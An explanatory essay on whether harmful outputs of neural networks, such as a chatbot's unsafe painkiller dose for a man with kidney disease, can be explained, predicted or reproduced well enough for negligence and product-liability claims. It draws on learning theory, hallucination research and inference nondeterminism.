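# Whether harmful outputs of trained neural networks can be explained or predicted for legal accountability

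## What does a court need to have explained or predicted?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They steer cars, screen job applicants and, as chatbots, answer questions about law, money and health. When an output hurts someone and that person sues, a judge or jury has to decide who bears the loss. The company that built the network may argue that nobody can explain the output or could have predicted it. How much that argument helps the company depends on what the court has to establish.

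### Networks, training and outputs

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Software converts the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers stored in the network, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sums. The last of many layers gives the output. The stored numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. They are set by a training program, not chosen individually by engineers. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Once training has fixed the parameters, the network computes a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, called its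 learned function.

A court looking for fault will usually look at the choices people made in developing the system. In the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) describe machine learning as "generally statistical in nature" but stress that humans write the source code and choose the data for training and testing.

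Chatbots run on language models, which are networks trained to continue a text. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose every reply to a certain question reaches the words "the maximum daily dose is", and the network then gives a safe figure a 97 percent probability and a dangerous figure 3 percent. About three in a hundred people who ask will read the dangerous figure, even though the learned function is the same for all of them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn lawyers in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that identical inputs can lead to different outcomes.

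A question about "the output" can be about a single output or a kind of output. A single output is one answer on one occasion, such as the figure that one user read. A kind of output is a class of answers, such as dangerous medical advice. Its failure rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which the system produces it (3 percent in the example). Even someone who knows that rate exactly cannot tell which future users will get the bad figure.

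### What the injured person can claim

Most American injury law is state law, and its most common claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To count as the cause, the breach must be a but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. The link must also be direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. This usually depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian, the duty is to drive with care, the breach is looking away from the road, and the but-for question is whether the crash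 would have happened if the driver had been watching. Negligence concerns the conduct of a person or a company, so a network's maker can be negligent but the network itself cannot.

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury, but need not prove that the seller was careless. The Congressional Research Service notes that one reason courts give for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure the loss better than the person it injured.

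The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but in some circumstances courts must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

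An American claimant may first have to argue that a chatbot is a product rather than a service. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one answer will suit every use of AI. They would put some uses under negligence, some under product liability and others under rules specific to those uses.

In a different sort of claim, the claimant wants the explanation itself. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) argues that EU data protection law gives people a right to reasons when an automated system makes a decision about them, such as whether they get a loan. An applicant can want those reasons without having suffered any injury.

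### How sure a court has to be

In an American civil case, the claimant must prove the facts by a preponderance of the evidence. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, equates that phrase with "more likely than not". In the European Union, national law sets the standard, which can be stricter. A German judge, for example, must normally be convinced of a fact, not just find it more likely than not.

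Neither standard requires scientific certainty. Scientists can leave a question open while the evidence is thin, and they can reopen it later. The National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025) gives the example of two chemists who proposed in the 1970s that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer. Researchers discovered the severe thinning over Antarctica eight years later, and scientists kept revising the hypothesis after that. A judge has to decide the case with the evidence available. American judges may therefore admit expert testimony on questions where scientists have reached no consensus, and if two experts disagree but both used sound methods, the jury can hear both. In a 2017 ruling on vaccines, the EU's Court of Justice similarly allowed national judges to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even where the science was unsettled,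 according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a legal commentary.

Courts have also learned from litigation over drugs and chemicals to distinguish whether a substance can cause a harm from whether it did so in a particular case. The National Academies explain that the claimant must show both, which are called general causation and specific causation.

A claim about a network can have the same structure. Imagine that a company left out a safety filter, and that tests find three dangerous replies in every 10,000 without the filter and one in every 10,000 with it. The omission plainly can lead to dangerous replies. Did it lead to this one? If the filter only ever removes dangerous replies and never adds any, then two of every three would not have occurred with the filter in place, so the chance that the omission made the difference is

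(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67 percent.

On the numbers alone, that is more likely than not, but a court might still want more. ASCL's *AI's “Black Box” Problem* points out that judges apply burdens of proof by assessing the individual case before them, not by forecasting the most likely result from a larger set of cases.

### A dose for a man with kidney disease

In a hypothetical case, a man with chronic kidney disease and back pain tells a general-purpose chatbot that his kidneys are weak and asks how much of a common painkiller he can take. The reply gives a daily dose that a healthy adult could tolerate but that is dangerous for him, and contains no warning. He takes that dose for a week and his kidneys fail. He has a screenshot of the reply, and he sues the company that built and runs the chatbot.

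Why did the chatbot give him that dose? Four people could answer correctly and each mean something different by "why".

- An engineer who studies this one reply might find that the words about his kidneys had almost no effect on the probabilities from which the software drew the figure. That explains why this output appeared.
- A tester who has tried thousands of dosing questions might report that the chatbot often gives the standard adult dose when a user mentions an illness and then asks for a number. That explains the output as an instance of a tendency.
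- Someone on the training team might trace the tendency to a design choice: the company trained the model to prefer short, confident answers and used hardly any examples about patients with other illnesses.
- A manager might recall seeing the test results, judging the failure rate tolerable and approving the launch. That explains why people released the system.

Each answer requires different evidence. The engineer needs the model and a record of the conversation, while the tester only needs to be able to question the chatbot. Explaining the design requires training records and, ideally, a version built differently for comparison. The manager's account relies on emails, minutes and testimony, the kind of evidence courts have always handled.

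### Which legal question needs which explanation

Breach of duty depends mostly on why people released the system: what they tested, what they knew and which precautions they took. The system's tendency to cause harm also matters, because a launch that is reasonable at one failure rate may be reckless at another. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger's *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* rejects the defence "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" and calls for producers to explain how they dealt with their products' unpredictability. To judge foreseeability, a court needs to know whether the kind of harm that occurred could have been predicted.

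To decide whether a system is defective, a court most needs to know how the system tends to behave. Buiten and colleagues write that a court may need to know the failure rate of a whole fleet of systems and the situations in which they fail. Fresz and colleagues likewise place product liability among the fields where the law examines the model as a whole, unlike the right to reasons, which concerns one decision. They add that being unable to foresee what a system will do in one particular dangerous situation does not excuse its manufacturer. The EU's Court of Justice set a precedent in 2015 when, as Mondaq reports, it held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

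The design choice matters where a US court requires a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the risk. Such a choice can be hard to see from outside. Cen and colleagues describe a DNA-matching program called FST, whose published method did not indicate that the code discarded certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. An audit of the source code uncovered this step, which overstated the likelihood of guilt.

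To decide causation, a court has to return to the single output. In the dosing case, it must decide whether the company's breach, or the product's defect, caused this reply, and whether the dose caused the kidney failure. The second is a medical question that can be answered without understanding the network. For the first, the court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had acted with care or sold a safer design. That comparison does not require a complete account of the network's arithmetic, but it still concerns one reply to one man. A court may also need to know how a system reached one output when it judges a person who relied on it. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a physician who followed a wrong recommendation, where the court must ask whether the mistake should have been evident.

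Commentators disagree about how much of this a court needs. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) says courts will have to understand an AI system's processes and technical parameters in detail. Abraham and Sharkey argue that the usual tests, whether the defendant behaved reasonably and whether the design was defective, do not depend on how the AI reached its decision. They have the better argument on breach and defect, because witnesses, documents and repeated tests can show how a company behaved and how often its product fails. Their argument is weaker on the first causal link. A company can concede that its chatbot was badly tested and still maintain that a well-tested one would have given this man the same answer. Someone then has to explain the reply or argue from how often such replies occur.

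Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges that ties the evidence to the claim. A judge would start from the least access to the system that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. A job applicant who alleges that hiring software discriminates might need permission to query the software, along with the instructions the employer gave it and a sample of applications. The applicant could use these to reproduce an imbalance in the results without examining the network's internals.

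### What each side would have to prove

In the dosing case, the user bears most of the burden of proof. The company can simply dispute his evidence, and has to prove something itself only when it raises a defence.

| Issue | The user must prove | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty (negligence) | The company owed him reasonable care and fell short of it, for instance by never testing dosing questions from people with kidney disease | It can dispute this with records of its tests, warnings and safeguards |
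| Foreseeability (negligence) | A reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm | It can argue that the harm was too remote |
| Defect (product liability) | The chatbot lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect; before some US courts, also that a reasonable alternative design existed | Under EU law it escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect |
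| Cause of the reply (both claims) | With due care, or without the defect, he would not have received this dose | It can argue that a careful company's chatbot would have given the same reply |
| Cause of the injury (both claims) | The dose made his kidneys fail | It can point to the disease he already had |
| Damage (both claims) | His injury and his losses | It can seek a smaller award by showing that he was partly at fault |

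He begins with a screenshot and his hospital records. The company has the model, the training data, the design documents and the logs. According to Cen and colleagues, it also has most of the expertise and computing power needed to interpret them.

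## How does standard theory describe a trained neural network?

The company in the dosing case holds a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Textbooks describe what such a file does in terms of probability. Most of these terms are older than chatbots and come from pattern recognition, the study of machines that sort things into classes, such as handwritten digits into 0 to 9 or cell samples into normal and abnormal.

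### Classes, boundaries and unavoidable errors

A classifier receives measurements of a case, written x, and has to name the class the case belongs to, written y. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the example of the abalone, a sea snail whose sex one might try to tell from the number of rings on its shell. Someone who had counted every abalone would have an easy job: for each number of rings, answer with the sex that is more common. In the textbook's counts, that means "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. In symbols, the best rule is

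answer = the class y with the largest p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability of class y among cases with measurements x. Nobody can count a whole population in practice, so a neural network estimates these probabilities from examples. The answer flips between eight and nine rings, and Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, call such a dividing line a decision boundary. A photograph consists of thousands of measurements instead of one, so its boundaries are surfaces that nobody can draw. A case that lies very close to one can change class after a tiny change in its measurements.

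Even the best rule makes many mistakes about abalones, because at most ring counts the two sexes are almost equally common. Among snails with a given number of rings, the rule is wrong as often as the rarer sex turns up. The average of those shares is the lowest error rate that any rule can reach with that measurement:

lowest possible error rate = average over x of min{ p(male | x), p(female | x) }.

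Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it in the same way, by averaging the smaller of the two probabilities over a sample of cases.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a defect on its own, since even the best possible classifier would give some. But the lowest achievable error rate depends on what the system measures, which its designers choose. Suppose 2 percent of adults of a certain age and weight cannot tolerate a certain dose. A system that uses only age and weight and approves the dose will be wrong about those 2 percent, while a system that also takes kidney disease into account can do better. *Introduction and Examples*, the opening chapter of a 1990s textbook on pattern recognition, describes choosing the right measurements as often the most important part of the design. The chapter also notes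 that a classifier can be allowed to answer that a case is too hard, and it treats the lack of this option as more often bad design than a deliberate choice. A diagnostic aid with this option could send doubtful patients to a senior doctor, and so might avoid errors that would be unavoidable if it always had to answer.

### What training looks for

Engineers begin by fixing a family of functions f(x; θ). The symbol θ stands for all the parameters together, and each setting of θ picks out one function from the family. They also choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows with how wrong an answer is. Given n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, the training program looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

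choose θ to reduce (1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),

where Σ means adding up over all n examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" here is just the name for average loss and has nothing to do with danger. An error that kills a patient and an error that wastes a minute of someone's time count the same unless engineers give the first a greater weight.

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn:

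p(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.03 if that probability was 97 percent and about 3.5 if it was 3 percent. This first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts the parameters to better predict text that people wrote, whether or not the text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference between likely text and true text with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should treat such sentences as quite likely, yet nearly all of them would be false if a program made them up. Companies follow pretraining with post-training, which adjusts the parameters to make the answers more useful and less often false. Neither stage produces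 a written rule, such as "warn people with kidney disease", that an engineer could later look up.

### What 10,000 tests can guarantee

The average loss on the training examples is known exactly, but a court or a customer cares about how the system will perform on new cases. The simplest guarantee about that comes from testing the finished system on examples that were not used to build it.

Suppose testers draw 10,000 dosing questions independently from those that users really ask. They put each one to the chatbot, and doctors mark each reply as safe or dangerous. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to stray from the true one. For n test cases and any margin ε,

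P( |observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side shrinks very fast as n grows. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) solves the inequality for the margin, given an accepted chance δ of being wrong. With δ at 5 percent and 10,000 cases, the result is

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) = √( ln 40 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136.

If doctors find 300 dangerous replies among 10,000, an observed rate of 3 percent, the testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate lies between about 1.6 and 4.4 percent. Higher confidence from the same tests requires a wider margin, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. At 99 percent confidence, the margin grows from about 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that halving the margin takes four times as many tests.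 Very rare failures need other methods, which belong to the question of prediction before release.

This calculation does not use the number of parameters, so the guarantee holds even for a network that nobody understands. A company therefore cannot cite its model's complexity as a reason for not knowing how often it fails. The guarantee requires that the testers drew the cases independently, from the same mix of questions that users will ask, and that engineers finished the model before anyone looked at the results. *Introduction and Examples* warns against picking the best of several classifiers by their scores on a test set, because the winner's score then no longer measures its true performance. A lawyer cross-examining a company's expert could ask how many versions the engineers tried on the same test.

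More important for an injured person, the guarantee applies to the average over one distribution of inputs, not to any particular input. If 1 percent of the users who ask about doses have kidney disease, and the chatbot gives all of them dangerous answers and everyone else safe ones, its overall failure rate is 1 percent. A test of 10,000 questions would include about 100 from people with kidney disease. The margin at 95 percent confidence for that group is 13.6 points, ten times the margin for the whole test. The results would still reveal that the system always fails these users, but only if the testers reported the group separately.

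### Why a good training score proves little

A company cannot use Hoeffding's inequality to justify relying on a network's training performance instead of fresh tests. The inequality applies to a function fixed before the data arrive, whereas training selects the function because it does well on those data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that the inequality does not even rule out the possibility that every training set is misleading about the function trained on it.

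The classic repair is to demand that the observed and true error rates be close for every function in the family at once, whichever one training picks. For a family of M functions, the margin becomes

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

This works well for small families but fails badly for a neural network. For example, a network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of about 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the margin is roughly 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the bound is true but useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also calls the method too crude for such networks, but keeps the principle that a shorter description of the learned function gives a tighter guarantee.

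Theorists had more refined ways to measure the flexibility of a family than counting its members. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) why those measures did not help much either. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so the images no longer predicted the labels. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained several ordinary networks on both versions. The results below are for training without regularisation, the usual techniques that discourage a network from memorising.

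| Network | True labels: correct on training images | True labels: correct on new images | Random labels: correct on training images | Random labels: correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The networks had memorised the random labels almost perfectly and learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network still fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels.

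A bound that depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples must hold for both versions of the experiment. Since the error on new images was about 90 percent in one version, the bound must be at least that high in the other, where Inception's error was 14 percent. Regularisation did not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues found that it often helped, but that networks without it could still do well on new images, and that some networks with it could still memorise noise. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the success of such flexible networks on new data as a puzzle to resolve.

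An expert who offers a court only a training score, even a perfect one, and a description of the network's architecture has not shown that the system is safe, because this evidence does not show how it behaves on new cases.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Networks that score almost the same on a fresh test can perform differently on altered inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image network 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters. On the standard test, all 50 scored about 75.9 percent, with a typical spread of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the spread grew to 2.4 points.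 The standard scores did not indicate which networks would do better on the pixelated images.

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different functions that score equally well. These functions can still give different outputs for the same input. In one experiment, randomly chosen pairs of networks trained by the same procedure disagreed on an average of 16 percent of the standard test images, although their overall accuracy was the same. On photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, they disagreed about half the time.

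The effect also appeared in systems closer to ones that people might sue over. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The versions performed alike on the ordinary test set but varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. In another experiment, they trained language networks to judge how similar two sentences are. The networks had nearly equal accuracy but differed widely in how closely their scores for professions tracked the share of women in those jobs. If an employer used one of these networks to sort applications, the random seed could affect the results for women.

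Underspecification leaves some trained versions of a system with a flaw that others lack. It differs from the more familiar problem of distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, so any well-trained version would tend to rely on it and fail on spots that doctors had not yet marked.

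That complicates the but-for question in the dosing case. An expert might retrain the model once with better data to show what a careful company's chatbot would have replied, but the new answer, whether safe or dangerous, may depend partly on the seed. Training several versions and reporting how many give the dangerous dose would be much better evidence, though expensive for a large model. The findings do not excuse the company on defect, however, because choosing one of 50 equally accurate versions without testing for the required behaviour is still someone's decision. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need to test directly for that behaviour, and their results suggest that a developer can often require it without losing accuracy on the standard test.

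### Why language models produce falsehoods

Some kinds of wrong answer have a general statistical explanation. Kalai and Vempala studied "arbitrary" facts, which no rule connects to other facts. For example, a model cannot work out a person's birthday unless it appears in the training text. They considered a calibrated language model, which produces each type of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent.

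Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about a birthday that appears only once. A classic estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, takes that share, 20 percent, as the chance that the next birthday in further text would be one not seen before. A calibrated model has to leave about as much probability for unseen birthdays. But it has no way to tell the right dates from the wrong ones, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. So nearly all of that 20 percent will be false. In outline, the theorem is

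rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

It holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. It counts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a certain threshold, and then asks how often this sorting is wrong on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. For a pretrained model, the rate of false output is at least about twice that misclassification rate. If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and almost everything the model writes about them can be wrong. This links falsehoods to the causes of error that researchers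 already knew from pattern recognition:

- Arbitrary facts that are rare in the training text tend to come out wrong, while facts repeated many times, such as the capitals of countries, rarely do.
- Some models represent a task badly. Asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It received the word in chunks of several letters. A related model that spelled the word out first reached the right answer, 1.
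- Some questions are too hard for any feasible computation, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.
- A question may differ greatly from anything in the training text, which is distribution shift again.
- The training text may itself be false, and the model reproduces the error.

The theory predicts kinds of output, not individual outputs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Someone who knew the theory could have expected a false date but could not have predicted which one.

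The bound has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports simulations by Miao and Kearns in which false output rose and fell with the novelty of the training data, as the bound predicts. However, the mathematics defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in the original framework is a statement that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as wrong for making a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

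The theorem also does not excuse every falsehood a model produces. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce falsehoods about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as references to published articles. Invented references, for which courts have fined lawyers, must therefore have other causes. The lower bound applies to pretrained models, and developers can deliberately break calibration in post-training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never produce a falsehood.

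Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that finished chatbots still hallucinate because of the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers scores higher than one that sometimes declines. On a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors. The paper proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent.

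The paper also tests a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A claimant could present this check as a reasonable alternative design, and the company would reply that it would also have removed useful answers.

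In the dosing case, the theory helps the company only if the information was obscure. Advice on a rare combination of illness and drug might appear in the training text once or never. But many leaflets and websites warn about common painkillers and weak kidneys, so the shortage of data that causes errors about birthdays does not explain a missing warning. Another cause, such as the preference for short, confident answers, becomes more likely.

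### Does an output have "no explanation"?

Given a network's parameters, its input, the software and the random draws, an engineer can list every multiplication and addition that led to each word of the output. This list is causal in the sense a court cares about, because the engineer can change one word of the input, rerun the arithmetic and see exactly what the network would have produced instead. A company that says nobody can explain its network's output is therefore wrong if it means that no record of causes exists.

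The full list of steps is too long for anyone to read. In a typical language model with 10 billion parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 4 trillion steps. Someone who read one step per second without sleeping would need about 127,000 years to finish, and would still not know why the chatbot ignored the man's kidneys. There is no short account, in terms that people use, that is accurate enough for a reader to anticipate what the network would do in similar cases.

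People often cannot give such an account of themselves. *Introduction and Examples* observes that we cannot state the rules by which we recognise a face, although botanists can state the rules they use to identify a plant. How much this matters depends on the task. A machine that reads postcodes does not need to explain its readings, but the chapter considers "black boxes" unacceptable for some tasks, however well they perform. It mentions misdiagnoses and a civilian airliner mistaken for an enemy aircraft.

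Theory does not guarantee that what a network learned can be described briefly. For the networks that memorised 50,000 random labels, no complete description can be brief, because no rule much shorter than the list of labels can reproduce them. A single output can still have a simple explanation. For example, such a network may call a frog a truck because that image was labelled "truck" in training. Networks trained on real data presumably contain both regularities that can be described briefly and exceptions that cannot. Experiments are needed to determine which of them produced a given output.

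A witness who testifies that an output "cannot be explained" should have to say what is missing. Disclosing the full arithmetic would not be enough, and the EU's Court of Justice has said that a formula alone is not an explanation. But the engineer in the dosing case found that the words about the man's kidneys had almost no effect on the output. That finding is short enough to use, and anyone with the model and the conversation can check it by deleting those words and running the model again.

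## Can the harmful output be reconstructed and reproduced?

Deleting the words about the man's kidneys and rerunning the chatbot is informative only if the rerun uses the same model under the same conditions. If an investigator can first reproduce the original reply word for word, the court has good reason to trust the reconstruction, and the investigator can then change one thing at a time. The man's screenshot is not enough to reconstruct those conditions, because the network also received text he never saw.

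### What an investigator has to recover

Chatbot companies usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. Many chatbots also search the web or a collection of files and add what they find to the input. The software then draws each token according to settings, the most important of which is the temperature. This controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the draw depends on random numbers, which a computer can repeat if it starts from the same seed.

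| What to recover | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, or a car's sensor record | The company; a user may have only a screenshot | Until the user or the company deletes it |
| The exact model version | The company | As long as the company archives it, even after withdrawing it from sale |
| Hidden instructions and retrieved documents | The company, or another business that built a service on its model | They can change at any time, so only a copy from that day is reliable |
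| Sampling settings and seed | The company or that other business | Settings may stay the same for months; the seed is lost at once unless the software logs it |
| Hardware, software and server load | The company, or the cloud provider it rents from | Hardware and software last until the next upgrade; load changes from moment to moment |

Researchers who study chatbots also have trouble reproducing outputs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells them to report the model version, its configuration and the date, and to keep the raw outputs. This is partly because companies change their services without announcing it, so the same chatbot may be running a different model a year later.

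Courts can order companies to hand over chat logs. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Affirms OpenAI Must Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Chat Logs* (2025) reports such an order in a copyright case. But an order cannot bring back a log that no longer exists, so an injured person's lawyer should ask the company as early as possible to preserve its records. Physical evidence also needs to be preserved. Insurers often write off a car after a serious crash, and in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) a lawyer advises owners to have the car put on hold until someone has worked out what happened.

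### Why the same question can get different answers

Even a complete set of records may not reproduce the reply, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, adds 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 in a 16-bit format that can hold only whole numbers for totals this large. Adding from left to right gives 1253.4, which rounds to 1253, and then 1276.4, which rounds to 1276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and then 1276.8, which rounds to 1277.

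A neural network computes very long sums, and chips save time by splitting them into parts. To serve many people cheaply, a company's server processes their requests in batches. The chip uses whichever split is fastest for the size of the batch, so the order of addition, and with it the rounding, depends on how many other people are using the chatbot at that moment.

The differences are tiny, but they can decide which token is chosen when two candidates are almost equally probable, even at a temperature of zero. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time on a small language model, then ran them again in batches of changing size. In most of the replies they plotted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched to the end. After the first difference,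 the two versions usually had almost no matching tokens.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. According to Nowrin, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies agreed for only the first 102 tokens. The team then rewrote the routines that do the adding so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. A post on OpenAI's user forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that one test took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

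Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to give repeatable results, but these modes do not always succeed. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each program. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on one small model, but on another, all four failed some comparisons of every type, including tests that changed only the batch or the way the server split a long prompt. Qin and colleagues also built their own system, with a computer-checked proof that such changes cannot affect the result. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but is still slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

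Exact replay is possible, but it can slow the server. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's repeatable mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own method applies the extra checking only to the requests that need it, and a company could use something like it for medical questions. The company has to decide this in advance, because if the original reply came from an ordinary server, switching on a repeatable mode later will not recreate the original rounding. Saving the seed does not solve this either, since replies can differ even when the user fixes both the sampling settings and the seed (*CoRun*, 2026).

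### What a thousand reruns can show

When exact replay fails, an expert can run the same conversation many times and count how often the harmful output appears. Suppose the company in the dosing case still has the model, the hidden instructions and the settings. The expert submits the man's conversation 1,000 times, with fresh random draws each time, and doctors find the dangerous dose in 30 of the replies. The estimated rate is 3 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is

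0.03 ± 1.96 × √( 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.011,

or about 1.9 to 4.1 percent. This is narrower than the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which would be 4.3 points either way, because the formula takes into account that the count of a rare event varies little from one test to the next.

The result is the chance that the chatbot gives the dangerous dose to someone who types exactly what this man typed. It doesn't measure the chatbot's failure rate across all dosing questions, but it answers a company's claim that the reply was a one-off.

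If the dangerous dose had never appeared in 1,000 runs, its true rate under the reconstructed conditions would very probably be below 0.4 percent. The company might then suggest that the screenshot is fake. The man might reply that the company has changed its hidden instructions since he used the chatbot. Without a dated copy of those instructions, nobody could tell from the reruns who is right.

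An expert who has the parameters can also get a probability without random draws. The expert feeds in the conversation and the recorded reply up to where the dose appears, then reads off the probability that the model gives to the dangerous figure. This is quick and precise, but it covers only that one wording, while reruns also count the many other ways the chatbot may lead up to the same bad advice.

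Server load affects these estimates much less than exact replay. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when four models were run in batches of different sizes. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 changed much less. A dangerous figure with a probability of 3 percent would stay near 3 percent under heavy load, although the load could still change the sentences before it.

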